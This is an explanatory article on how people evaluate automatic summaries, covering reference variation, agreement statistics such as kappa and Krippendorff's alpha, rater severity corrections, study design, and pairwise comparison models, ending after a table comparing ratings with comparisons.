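# Human Evaluation of Summaries: Rating Methods and Disagreement Between Crowdworkers and Experts

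## Background: judging summaries and measuring agreement between judges

Automatic summarization uses software to produce a short text that keeps the important content of a longer text or of a set of documents on one topic. In human evaluation, people judge how good these summaries are. They may rate a summary on a scale, choose the better of two, or count the facts it conveys. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) note in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* that researchers generally treat such judgments as the most reliable evidence and use them to check cheaper automatic measures. But judges often disagree, and much of the research on human evaluation tries to work out what their disagreement means.

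### No single right answer

Summaries have no answer key, because two competent people who read the same documents will choose different content and different words. Harman and Over (2004) measured this variation in *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation*. For each of 20 sets of about ten documents, they compared two 50-word summaries by different people. On average, only 15% of the distinct words used across the two summaries appeared in both. In 14 of the 20 pairs, the summaries had no three-word sequence in common. For 200-word summaries, the proportion of shared words rose only to about 20%.

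The pair of summaries with the most words in common dealt with the Exxon Valdez oil spill, but one writer gave the size of the spill as 8.4 million gallons and the other as 11.3 million. One also mentioned the criminal charges, while the other gave the cost of the cleanup. The pair with the least in common dealt with crashes of US military aircraft. One writer described in general terms how often crashes happen and when the press notices them, while the other listed the lost aircraft by type and year. Neither summary is clearly wrong, and which is better depends on what the reader wanted to know.

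The usual automatic alternative to human evaluation is ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with one or more reference summaries, which people wrote for comparison. Casola, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, found it in 79% of the recent summarization papers they surveyed. Zhou, You and colleagues (2026), in *LOOMSUM*, still report it for a new summarizer of financial documents.

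Scoring a summary by its overlap with a human-written reference can be unreliable because even two human summaries overlap so little. Casola and colleagues scored human summaries against other people's summaries of the same text, and the averages on three datasets fell between 25 and 29 on a common variant of ROUGE, which runs from 0 to 100. They also ranked the same summarizers repeatedly, drawing different references each time. With one reference per document, which is all that most datasets have, two such rankings were often only weakly correlated, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Rankings were much more stable on a dataset of one-line summaries, perhaps because writers have less room to differ in so short a text. On other datasets, the top-ranked system can depend on who wrote the reference, which is the main reason to have people judge the summaries instead.

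### Hired assessors and the cheap alternative

Much of the early evidence about how people judge summaries comes from two campaigns that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organized. The Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) ran from 2001 to 2007. They aimed to advance automatic summarization and let researchers take part in large-scale experiments, according to NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*. In 2008 the work moved to the summarization track of the new Text Analysis Conference (TAC), according to NIST's *TAC 2008 Summarization Track*. Research groups ran their systems on a common set of documents, and NIST's assessors judged the output.

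In the first year, those assessors were ten retired information analysts. Harman and Over report that the analysts assembled 60 sets of documents, wrote reference summaries at several lengths, and then judged the summaries that fifteen research groups' systems had produced for half of those sets. A judge went through a reference summary one clause-sized unit at a time and marked how much of that unit the system's summary expressed: all, most, some, hardly any or none. Earlier experience had suggested that judges found this easier than making a single judgment of a whole summary.

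NIST kept changing the procedure until 2008 and then kept it fixed, which makes the TAC years unusually good for study. Owczarzak, Conroy and colleagues (2012), in *An Assessment of the Accuracy of Automatic Evaluation in Summarization*, count between 43 and 58 automatic summarizers a year from 2008 to 2011, working on 44 to 48 topics. Eight assessors supplied four reference summaries for each topic. They scored how much important content each summary carried, using the Pyramid method of counting facts; how well it met a stated information need, which NIST called Responsiveness; and how readable it was. Papers on DUC and TAC call these assessors experts, but many later studies use the word for people with experience in summarization or language processing, so it is worth checking who the experts were in each study.

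The main expense in human evaluation is experts' time. Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, estimated that a judge needs 25 minutes to read or skim ten source documents and 5 minutes to assess each 100-word summary of them, so comparing two systems on one topic takes 35 minutes. They considered 30 topics the minimum for a robust result, which would take 17.5 hours with only one judge per summary.

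Amazon Mechanical Turk offered a less expensive option. It is an online marketplace where anyone can post small tasks and pay for each one completed. The crowdworkers who do them usually get no training from the person paying. Gillick and Liu paid $55 for 704 judgments, with two workers scoring each summary from eight systems on 44 topics. By their formula, a single expert would have needed about 48 hours to judge each summary once. Part of the saving came from showing workers two reference summaries instead of the ten documents. Crowds are also fast. Dai and colleagues cite a project by Gao and Wan that collected 7,000 crowd annotations in a day, then spent about ten days getting 4,200 from three students.

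### Measuring agreement

Measures of inter-annotator agreement show how often different judges give the same item the same judgment, or how close their judgments are. The simplest is percent agreement, the percentage of items on which two judges agree.

Suppose two judges read 100 summaries and mark whether each contains a factual error. The counts below are adapted from an example about dialogue utterances in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement measures.

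| | Judge A: error | Judge A: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge B: error** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Judge B: no error** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The judges agree on 20 + 50 = 70 summaries, or 70%. Yet two people who never opened the summaries and marked them at random would agree on some too. Chance-corrected agreement takes that luck out:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

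The numerator is how much the judges agreed beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have agreed beyond chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score means worse than chance.

Researchers disagree about how to estimate expected agreement, which is how often judges would agree if they were guessing. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two judges, bases the estimate on how often each judge picks each option. Judge A marks an error in 30% of summaries and judge B in 40%, so by chance both would mark an error in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of summaries and both would mark none in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Expected agreement is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.35. A simpler coefficient, S, assumes that a guesser picks every option equally often. With two options, expected agreement is 0.5, and the same 70% observed agreement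 gives a score of 0.40. Both scores make the agreement look much weaker than the raw 70% does.

The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. If both judges find 95% of summaries free of errors, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95 × 0.95 plus 0.05 × 0.05). Observed agreement of 90% is then slightly worse than chance, as Artstein and Poesio point out. Careful judges looking for rare errors can therefore end up with a low kappa despite agreeing on nearly everything. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these measures, James (2026) lists alternatives that are less sensitive to the imbalance and notes that researchers often report the raw percentage next to the corrected one, which seems the least a reader should expect.

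With three or more judges, only some of them may agree on an item. Fleiss' kappa therefore scores each item by the share of pairs of judges who agree. If two of three judges prefer summary X and the third prefers Y, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores one third. The measure averages these scores over all items and then corrects for chance agreement, which it estimates from how often all the judges together gave each answer. It needs the same number of judgments for every item. Although both measures are called kappa, Fleiss' does not quite extend Cohen's, which estimates chance agreement from each judge's own distribution of answers. Artstein and Poesio blame the naming for years of confusion in published results.

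Ordinary kappa is poorly suited to ratings on a scale, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. This matters for the TAC data. Only one assessor scored each topic, so two experts can't be compared on the same summary, but some systems submitted identical summaries, and Gillick and Liu found 226 such pairs in the 2009 data. On a ten-point scale of overall quality, the assessor gave both copies the same score in 119 pairs (53%) and scores at most one point apart in 211 (93%). These assessors look fairly steady if a one-point difference counts as partial agreement, but careless if only exact matches count.

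Krippendorff's alpha gives credit for near misses. It works from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The user of alpha chooses how to measure the distance between two scores, often using the squared difference for numerical ratings. Suppose one judge gives three summaries 2, 3 and 5, and another gives them 3, 3 and 4. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, so the observed disagreement averages 0.67. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference over every possible pair of the six scores, regardless of which summary each belongs to. Here it is 2.13, so alpha is 1 − 0.67 / 2.13, or 0.69. If every mismatch counted equally, the same scores would give an alpha of only 0.17. Alpha can also be calculated for any number of judges and when some scores are missing. Two published alphas are comparable only if they use the same distance measure.

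Often, though, researchers want to know whether two groups of judges would rank summarization systems in the same order, regardless of the scores they give, and for this they use a rank correlation. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Four systems make six pairs, so if the rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbors, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho, another common choice, uses the differences in rank. Both range from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. A high correlation does not imply agreement, since two judges' scores correlate perfectly even when one judge always scores two points below the other.

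The chance correction also lets one compare tasks that offer different numbers of options. Take two agreement rates that come up again in OpenAI's summarization work, 60% on a choice among four summaries and 73% on a choice between two. The 73% looks clearly better. But a uniform guesser matches another on a quarter of four-way choices and on half of two-way choices:

- Four options: (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.47
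- Two options: (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

So the two rates are practically the same result. The comparison assumes uniform guessing, which is reasonable when summaries appear in random order and judges pay no attention to position. If both judges picked the left-hand summary 70% of the time, chance agreement on two options would be 0.58 and the corrected figure would drop to 0.36. In the four-summary case, if one summary is so bad that nobody would pick it, the choice is really among three, and the corrected figure for 60% agreement is 0.40.

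The second decimal of an agreement score is also unreliable when the sample is small. An agreement rate of 73% on 100 comparisons has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 82%, or 0.29 to 0.63 after correction for chance. James recommends reporting such intervals and warns against fixed cut-offs for good agreement, since a value that would be poor for a simple labeling task may be respectable for a subjective one.

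### What agreement cannot prove

Agreement shows that judges are consistent with each other, but not that they are right. Artstein and Poesio compare judges to witnesses, who may tell the same story because they share the same prejudice. Two people who always prefer the longer summary will agree every time, whatever the summaries contain. James notes that tight deadlines push judges toward superficial judgments and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

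With enough assumptions one can still get from agreement to accuracy. Suppose that one of two summaries really is better, that each judge finds it with the same probability *p*, and that the judges' errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Setting this to 0.73 and solving gives *p* = 0.84, so 73% agreement is consistent with judges who are each right about 84% of the time. That looks better than the 0.46 above, though both figures describe the same data. Under these assumptions, adding judges would also help, because a majority vote of three would be right about 93% of the time.

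Each of these assumptions can fail. The equation has a second solution, *p* = 0.16, so judges who were usually wrong would agree just as often, and we need outside knowledge to rule that out. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because they all believe a false statement that is fluently written, their accuracy can be well below 84% and a majority vote will repeat the mistake.

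There may also be no right answer. Suppose one summary is plainly better in 46% of pairs and every judge picks it, while in the other 54% the choice is a matter of taste and judges split evenly. Two judges then agree on all of the 46% and half of the 54%, or 73% of pairs, without either making an error. Judges who are right 84% of the time on every pair would agree at the same rate, so researchers can't distinguish the two situations using an agreement coefficient. They have to look at where the disagreements fall, ask judges for reasons, or check the answers against something outside the judging, such as the source text. The two accounts of the aircraft crashes suggest that taste accounts for a real share of the disagreement over summaries, at least when judges have no stated purpose to judge by.

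### Why rankings hold steady while single scores do not

Researchers can compare the scores of two sets of judges, or of a judge and an automatic measure, at two levels, which Dai and colleagues define formally. At the system level, researchers average each summarizer's scores over all the source texts and check whether the two sets of averages put the summarizers in the same order. At the summary level, they correlate the two sets of scores for the different summaries of each text, then average the correlations over texts. The same two sets of scores can agree closely at the system level but poorly at the summary level.

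Averaging is the reason. Suppose one system is truly half a point better than another on a ten-point scale, and every score carries a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The better system then scores higher on a single text about 64% of the time. When scores are averaged over 44 topics, it scores higher about 99% of the time, because the errors mostly cancel even though the judges are no more accurate.

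DUC's side experiments show this with real judges. In the 2001 data, Harman and Over had one person score the same system summaries against two different references, and the two scores differed on average by 48% of the higher one. The next year they kept the reference fixed and added three judges, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores was again about 48%. In 2003 they varied both the reference and the judge, and the gap rose to 69%. Scores for a single document set are therefore close to useless on their own, and Harman and Over warn against relying on them. Yet the systems' overall scores correlated across references and judges, at 0.64 in the first experiment, 0.72 to 0.84 in the second and 0.79 to 0.90 in the third. Harman and Over call this stability surprising, but a correlation of 0.64 still allows many systems to change rank.

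When systems are compared, judges' errors cancel only if they affect all systems equally or at random. DUC had one judge score every summary of a given document set, so a harsh judge was harsh to every system. A judge who was harsh to some systems and lenient to others would distort the comparison, but in the 2003 data Harman and Over found no more of this than noise would produce (*p* = 0.29). That result covers ten assessors with similar backgrounds. If a whole group of judges favored one kind of summary, averaging over more documents would not remove the error.

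Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation*, tested how much an inconsistent assessor affects the ranking of systems. They again used TAC's pairs of identical summaries, about 60 per assessor in 2011, to compute an alpha for each assessor's self-consistency. For Responsiveness, the most consistent assessor scored 0.93 and the least consistent 0.49. When they removed the least consistent assessor's topics and ranked the systems again, the new ranking correlated with the old at 0.986 (Spearman's rho). Removing the two least consistent assessors gave 0.946. Some of this correlation is expected because the rankings share most of their data. With seven assessors, removing one takes away only about a seventh of the topics. The test therefore shows that one erratic assessor in seven does little harm to a ranking, but not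 that a new panel would have produced the same ranking.

The erratic assessor did affect the results for individual summaries. Owczarzak and colleagues correlated a version of ROUGE with each assessor's scores for single summaries and averaged the correlations over assessors. For Pyramid scores, the average was 0.77, compared with 0.95 for whole systems. Leaving out the least consistent assessor raised the single-summary average to 0.83. Anyone who needs to know which of two particular summaries is better cannot average over topics. Only more judges for the same summaries can help, and they help only with errors that the judges do not share.

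Averaging also explains how ROUGE lasted so long despite its weakness on single texts. Owczarzak and colleagues, in their separate study of automatic metrics, used four references per topic and more than 40 topics. ROUGE ranked pairs of systems in the same order as the Pyramid scores in 89% of cases, and in the same order as Responsiveness in 83%. In many of those pairs, one system was much better than the other. When two systems differed by less than 0.013 on the same ROUGE measure, the one with the lower ROUGE score had the higher human score about half the time.

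## Rating summaries on a scale

In many human evaluations, judges give each summary a Likert rating, a score on a short ordered scale such as 1 to 5, for its overall quality or for one aspect of it. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) surveyed papers from 2017 to 2019 that introduced a new summarizer and found 58 in which people compared systems. Those papers contained 95 human evaluations, of which 43 used ratings, about three times as many as used pairwise comparisons.

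Ratings remain common. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people rated summaries written by humans and by five recent language models. They used a scale of 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of two models on coherence. One judge's scoring habits can change the result when the gaps are this small.

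### What the judge sees

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings that many later studies reuse. Five crowdworkers and three experts scored the output of 16 systems on 100 news articles. The experts had written papers or a thesis on summarization. Each judge saw an article with five summaries in random order and scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four aspects. One of the five was always the reference summary, so that judges had a common point of comparison across groups of summaries.

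The reference summaries were a poor standard for comparison. The articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail, and many of the references were bullet points joined into a paragraph, some with links or teasers for other stories. The experts gave the references an average of 3.26 for coherence, lower than they gave most of the systems.

Some researchers save time by not showing judges the source. Gillick and Liu showed crowdworkers two references instead, and noted that nobody had studied what bias this might introduce. One risk is that when a summary contains a fact that neither reference mentions, the judge can't tell whether the system found it in the documents or made it up. Judges need neither source nor reference for questions about language alone. Steen and Markert had people rate only coherence and repetition because judging content would have required the article.

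### Aspects and anchors

The four aspects in SummEval are now standard vocabulary. Fabbri and colleagues define them as follows:

- Coherence is the quality of all the sentences taken together. The summary should build from sentence to sentence into an organized account of its topic, and should not be a heap of related information.
- Consistency is factual agreement with the source. The summary should contain only statements that follow from the source, and judges penalize invented facts.
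- Fluency is the quality of individual sentences, which should be grammatical and free of formatting and capitalization errors.
- Relevance is the selection of content. The summary should include only important information, and judges penalize redundancy and excess.

One summary in the data shows why it helps to rate these four qualities separately. The summary, about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, mentioned twice in one sentence that he dropped his rifle and described the incident as "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency, 4.3 for relevance, 3.3 for coherence and 1.7 for fluency. A single overall score would not have shown that its only serious fault was its language.

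Judges also need anchors, which are descriptions of what particular scores mean. OpenAI's 2020 project on summarization used a seven-point scale with anchors at 1, 4 and 7. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reprint the rubric, which comes to this in short form:

| | 1 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coherence** | Impossible to understand | Errors or confusing phrasing make it a bit hard to follow | Perfectly clear |
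| **Accuracy** | Completely wrong or made up | At least one substantial statement that is missing from the source or contradicts it | Nothing incorrect or misleading |
| **Coverage** | Nothing relevant | At least one important piece of information missing | Everything important for understanding the situation |
| **Overall** | Terrible | Okay, with much room for improvement | Excellent |

Accuracy has an additional rule that a summary can score at most 5 if it makes any statement, however small, that the source does not support. Even a correct detail from outside the article therefore lowers the maximum score by two points. A score of 6 is presumably for summaries that make no unsupported statement but are slightly misleading.

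The two schemes overlap less than their labels suggest. OpenAI's coherence covers grammar as well as clarity, so it includes much of SummEval's fluency. SummEval's relevance penalizes padding but OpenAI's coverage does not, so a long summary that includes everything could score well on coverage and badly on relevance. When rating overall quality, labelers could consider anything they thought important, so two people could agree on every aspect and still give different overall scores.

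### Averages and the size of the scale

Researchers usually average the judges' scores for each summary, then average over summaries to score the system. This treats the steps of the scale as equal, but *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees they are. Under OpenAI's accuracy rule, two systems that make very different errors can get the same average. Suppose one system adds a trivial unsupported detail to a fifth of its summaries, which score 5, and the rest score 7. A second system gets 14 out of 15 summaries perfectly right and makes up the other one entirely, for a score of 1. Both systems average 6.6. Few readers would trust the two equally, but only the distribution of scores shows the difference.

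The number of points on the scale seems to have little effect on reliability. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items, 25 of them from SummEval, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The reliability of the panel's average score, measured with an intraclass correlation that is 1 when scores are perfectly reliable, was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953, respectively. But the students could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment is weak evidence about scales that allow only whole numbers. Averaging twelve people's scores also hides much of the noise in individual scores.

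Labels can matter more. Jo and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which people avoided the lower half of a scale more when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although the wording at the ends was the same. People apparently took a negative number to mean the opposite of a quality, and zero to mean its absence. Jo and colleagues also had language models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity, and found that changing one feature of the scale moved about 20% of the texts into a different category. The raters in those experiments were models and none of the texts were summaries, but comparing average scores from two studies that used different scales would still be rash.

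### How judges distort scores

Judges use different parts of the scale. In Gillick and Liu's analysis of the 2009 TAC data, the assessors' average scores for overall quality ran from 3.0 to 6.1 out of 10. Their crowdworkers' averages ran from 1.0 to 9.5, though some of that range is due to chance because workers did only about five tasks on average. Differences between assessors accounted for 28% of the variation in the TAC scores, while differences between systems accounted for only 13%. This is troubling, even though the 28% overstates the effect of assessors' strictness, since each assessor had different topics and some topics are harder to summarize.

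Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish distinguish severity, a tendency to give low scores regardless of quality, from centrality, a tendency to stay in the middle of the scale. Of the 15 labelers in OpenAI's ratings of news summaries, three were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe labelers also gave mostly middle scores. Centrality is harder to spot than severity because it can leave a labeler's average unchanged while shrinking the gap between the scores of good and bad systems.

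Individual judges are also inconsistent. In the TAC 2009 pairs of identical summaries, the same assessor scored both copies but gave them the same overall score only about half the time (119 of 226 pairs). Linguistic quality scores were less consistent, and differed by two or three points in 27 pairs, compared with 15 for overall quality. If each overall score carries an independent random error, the differences between copies imply that this error has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. That may be an underestimate, since an assessor who noticed the duplicate could repeat the score. Averaging over 44 topics reduces such random errors, but it does not correct the scores of a judge who is always two points too harsh.

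A judge's overall impression of a summary can also influence their scores on every aspect, which psychologists call a halo effect. Fabbri and colleagues suspected this in their crowdworkers, whose scores varied by similar amounts on all four aspects. The crowdworkers gave the summary with the repeated "camera" average scores of 3.0 for coherence, 3.2 for consistency, 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for relevance, so there was little sign that the fault was in the language. This is at most weak evidence of a halo effect, because five people clicking at random would also average about 3 on every aspect. OpenAI's labelers also gave strongly related scores on their four aspects, but that may be because a good summarizer is good at several things. A better test would be to plant a single known fault in a summary and see which scores fall.

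Finally, scores bunch near the top when systems are good. According to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), 89% of human scores for consistency and 88% for fluency in the SummEval data it used were 5s, compared with 25% for coherence and 22% for relevance. Many of SummEval's systems copied most of their text from the article, which makes it hard to get facts or grammar wrong. Steen and Markert found that most ratings for repetition were 7 out of 7. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), Siledar, Nath and colleagues had three master's students with experience in the field rate summaries of product reviews on seven aspects. The students mostly gave 4 or 5, which Siledar and colleagues attribute to the quality of the language models that wrote most of the summaries.

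Bunched scores make it hard to tell good systems apart. They also lower chance-corrected agreement, as any very common answer does. When two of OpenAI's labelers rated the same summary for accuracy, they gave the same score 68.5% of the time, but a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was only 0.50. Harder source texts or stricter anchors might spread the scores out. Making judges rank the summaries may not help. If no summary repeats itself, for example, ranking them on repetition produces an arbitrary order.

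### Correcting for the judge

Harshness does the most damage when judges see different mixes of systems. Suppose that systems X and Y are equally good and that each summarizes the same four topics. One judge is lenient, the other scores two points lower, and the harsh judge happens to get three of Y's summaries but only one of X's. These are invented scores on a seven-point scale:

| Topic | System X | System Y |
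|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 (lenient judge) | 6 (lenient judge) |
| 2 | 5 (lenient judge) | 3 (harsh judge) |
| 3 | 6 (lenient judge) | 4 (harsh judge) |
| 4 | 3 (harsh judge) | 3 (harsh judge) |
| **Average** | **5.0** | **4.0** |

X appears to be a full point better. To repair the comparison, Gillick and Liu modeled each score as a sum:

score = baseline + judge + topic + system + error

On topics 1 and 4, the same judge scored both systems and gave them equal scores, so the difference between the systems is zero. On topics 2 and 3, the scores differ by two points, and since the systems are equal, this difference must come from the judges. Topics 2 and 4 are one point harder than the others. With these terms, the model reproduces all eight scores, and the advantage of X disappears. Real scores never fit exactly, so a computer finds the terms that minimize the total squared error.

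The correction works only because the judges' assignments overlap. If the lenient judge had scored all of X and the harsh judge all of Y, it would have been impossible to calculate whether low scores for Y were due to a harsh judge or a bad system.

A sum also treats the steps of the scale as equal. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, instead describes how likely a judge is to choose one score over the score just below it:

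log(P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)) = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*

Here P(*k*) is the probability of giving score *k*, *θ* is the quality of the summary, *δ* is how hard it is to score well on the aspect, *ρ* is the judge's severity and *τ* is the threshold for moving up to score *k*. Suppose a judge of average severity (*ρ* = 0) would be equally likely to give a summary a 5 or a 6. For a judge with a severity of 1, the odds of a 6 against a 5 fall to 0.37, which means choosing the 6 only 27% of the time when deciding between the two. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also gave each judge separate thresholds to capture centrality, the tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. A judge with this tendency has widely spaced thresholds, so only a very good or very bad summary will get an extreme score.

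They applied this to 6,312 of OpenAI's ratings of summaries from 19 sources, including human writers and the lead baseline. T5, an earlier Google model, had the highest raw average of the trained models. After the correction, two of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human references. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the severe labeler who kept to the middle of the scale had rated the larger of these two models.

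They call that result a proof of concept. They could not estimate a version of the model with a term for the source, so they fitted the model to each source separately, which makes comparisons between sources less secure. Most labelers also scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a harsh labeler should have lowered every source's scores about equally. The large change in the ranking is therefore surprising.

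The correction also leaves a lot of disagreement. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a similar model to the scores of all eight of SummEval's human judges. Even after accounting for the summary, the judge and the aspect being rated, its predictions typically missed the actual score by about 0.9 points on the five-point scale. Such models also usually assume that a judge is equally harsh toward everything, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes as potentially unrealistic. In the OpenAI data, the same labeler's estimated severity varied between sources of summaries, though some of those estimates rest on few ratings.

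### How many judges a study needs

When every judge scores every system on the same documents, a judge's harshness doesn't bias the comparison because it affects all systems alike. But a judge may also prefer one system's style, and with only three judges that preference can determine the result. Most of the significance tests in Steen and Markert's survey were *t*-tests or analyses of variance, which treat 300 scores from three people as 300 independent observations.

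Steen and Markert measured how often this leads to a false finding. They fitted a model to ratings from 60 crowdworkers, allowing each to differ in harshness and in which systems they preferred. Then they set all systems to equal quality and simulated new studies, each with 100 documents and three judgments per summary. A test at the usual 5% level should find a difference in 5% of such studies. When the same three judges rated every summary, the test found a difference in about 40% of studies. Even with 60 judges, the rate was about three percentage points too high.

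Readers can rarely check for this problem, because only 26 of the 95 evaluations in the survey fully described who judged what. In almost all of those 26, a few people judged everything. Steen and Markert recommend a mixed-effects model, which includes terms for each judge's harshness and preferences. Alternatively, researchers can divide the documents into blocks, give each block to different judges and average the scores within it, so each block supplies one independent result.

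They also found that collecting several judgments of the same summary, as most studies do, is a poor use of money when the aim is to rank systems. For the same number of judgments, studies were more likely to detect real differences between systems if they used more documents and collected only one judgment per summary. A second judgment of the same summary reduces only the error from the judge, while judging a summary of a new document also reduces the error from the choice of documents.

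Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five ratings per summary, because their correction requires different judges to score some of the same summaries. The number of ratings needed depends on what the scores are for. A study that only ranks systems can give each judge a separate set of documents, as long as that judge scores every system's summary of each document. If the scores of individual summaries matter, or if the researchers need to identify unreliable judges, several people have to score the same summaries.

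## Choosing between two summaries

In a pairwise comparison, a judge reads a source text and two summaries of it and decides which summary is better. A harsh judge and a lenient one can prefer the same summary even if they would rate it differently, so severity matters much less than it does in ratings. OpenAI used comparisons to train a summarizer and released almost 65,000 of them, all on summaries of Reddit posts (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*).

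### Forms of the task

The simplest form of comparison is a forced choice, in which judges must pick a summary even if they see no difference. Other studies allow ties. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, gave professional translators five options: either translation was much better, either was somewhat better, or the two were about the same. The extra options record the size of a difference, but judges may disagree about what counts as "much better", a problem that rating scales also have.

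In 2020, OpenAI's labelers used a nine-point scale to show how confident they were about which of two summaries was better. A labeler can be confident even when the difference in quality is small, for example when two summaries are nearly identical but one has a typo. Labelers used the scale differently from one another, so OpenAI worked out how high each labeler's confidence score had to be before their choices matched the researchers' 80% of the time.

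Judges can also compare more than two summaries at once. In OpenAI's first summarization project, in 2019, labelers picked the best of four. Four summaries make six pairs, and naming the best settles the three pairs that include it. In best-worst scaling, judges name both the best and the worst, which settles five of the six pairs and leaves only the middle two unordered. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, scored each item by the percentage of times judges chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst. A summary judged best in five of eight sets and worst in one would score 50%.

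The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of systems, and the 16 in SummEval would make 120 pairs per article. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) suggest reducing the number of comparisons with TrueSkill. This algorithm updates its estimate of each system's quality after every comparison, and by more when the result is surprising, so it can rank systems from a sample of the pairs. TrueSkill reproduced their ranking of three systems, but ranking so few is an easy test.

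### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley-Terry model converts choices into scores. It gives each summary, or each summarizer, a score *r*, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. If judges prefer A to B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. A win rate of 70% corresponds to a gap of 0.85, and 90% to a gap of 2.20. A system that won every comparison would have an infinite lead, so the scores are unreliable when there are few comparisons.

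Gaps add up, which lets the model predict the result for a pair that nobody compared. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A leads C by about 2.2 and should beat it 90% of the time. Suppose judges then compare A with C, and A wins only 75% of the time. No three scores can reproduce all three results, so a computer finds the scores that make the judges' choices most probable. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, A leads B by 0.99 and B leads C by 0.53:

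| Pair | Actual win rate | Win rate from fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 73% |
| B against C | 70% | 63% |
| A against C | 75% | 82% |

If errors this large persist with plenty of data, one number per system is too simple to describe what judges prefer.

The scores have no natural zero, since adding 10 to all of them leaves every gap unchanged. So they show which summaries judges prefer, but not whether any of them is good. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human reference summaries to zero. They used the same formula to train their reward model, which predicts which summary people will choose.

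### Do comparisons work better than ratings?

Comparing summaries should help most when they are close in quality, because two summaries that would both be rated 5 out of 5 can still differ. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) tested this with four summarizers and 100 articles from each of two news datasets. Crowdworkers either rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for factual consistency or picked the most and least consistent of the four.

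On the CNN/Daily Mail articles, the summarizers' average ratings all fell between 3.86 and 4.02. When Tang and colleagues split the judgments into two halves and scored the systems from each half, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.46 for ratings, but at 0.88 for best-worst scaling. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries, one system was clearly worse than the others, and ratings did about as well as best-worst scaling (0.93 and 0.90). Correlations over only four systems are unreliable, but agreement on individual summaries followed the same pattern.

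Steen and Markert had crowdworkers rate or rank five summaries of each article. Ranking produced much better agreement than rating on coherence but worse on repetition, where most summaries had no fault and the workers could not declare a tie. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the same translators marked errors in single translations and also chose between pairs. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for all three studies. The rows use different scoring rules, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

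| What people judged | Scored separately | Compared |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency, CNN/Daily Mail (Tang and colleagues) | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Factual consistency, XSum (Tang and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Coherence (Steen and Markert) | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Repetition (Steen and Markert) | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Chinese–English translation (Song and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| English–German translation (Song and colleagues) | 0.23 | 0.24 |

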